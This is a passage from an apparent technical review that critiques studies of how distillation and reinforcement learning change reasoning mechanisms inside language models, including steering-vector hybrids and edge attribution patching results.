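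The main objection is that the reasoning model runs alongside the base model throughout. It steers only 5% to 12% of tokens, which Venhoff and colleagues consider too few to dictate the answers. That seems right, but a disagreement between the models can signal to the base model that it is about to make a mistake, which is valuable help. Knowing when to check a result may also be the hardest part of reasoning, and in the experiment the reasoning model supplies that knowledge. So even if training teaches a model only when to reason, it could still create a large new mechanism.

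The base models' scores also look too low. Qwen2.5-32B did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on all three benchmarks, which suggests that it often failed to present or finish an answer properly. Part of the recovered gap may therefore come from fixing those failures rather than from better reasoning. A base model prompted with a few worked examples would be a useful control.

The low figures for distillation are even weaker evidence. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may reflect a failure to find good vectors. Distilled models also disagreed with their bases more often, so the hybrid had more to correct. Distillation does not always require large changes to the weights, either. Venhoff and colleagues cite separate work in which very small LoRA updates recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.

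### Changes across the whole network

Reinforcement learning may also change how widely a model uses its existing connections. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used edge attribution patching on four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Their version uses a single gradient to estimate how much the loss would rise without each connection. The loss was the model's uncertainty about the solution it had written. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that both models in a pair solved, with solutions of similar length.

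The average size of the scores mostly rose in the three pairs that used online reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own fresh attempts. The increases were 7%, 13% and 24% on one benchmark, with the longest passages that fitted in memory. The scores also became more varied and less dominated by a few very strong connections. In the fourth pair, trained with DPO, the average fell by 4% on the same benchmark and showed no consistent trend overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, since online training exposes the model to many different solutions.

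That explanation is plausible, but the DPO pair also differs in its starting model and data, and there is only one such pair. The name "activation intensity" is also a little misleading, because the score depends on gradients as well as activations. For a token that the model gives probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p, so it is twice as large at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.9, even if every signal inside the network is the same. A change in the model's confidence could therefore account for part of the increase.

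If the increase does reflect stronger signals, it is evidence that training amplified existing connections. It is weak evidence about rewiring, because an average over all connections doesn't show which ones grew or what they compute. All four starting models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, one of them by distillation from R1, so any mechanism built at that stage would count as pre-existing in this comparison. Researchers could test whether the stronger connections contribute to the improvement by restoring them to their earlier strength in the trained model and measuring how much of the improvement disappears.
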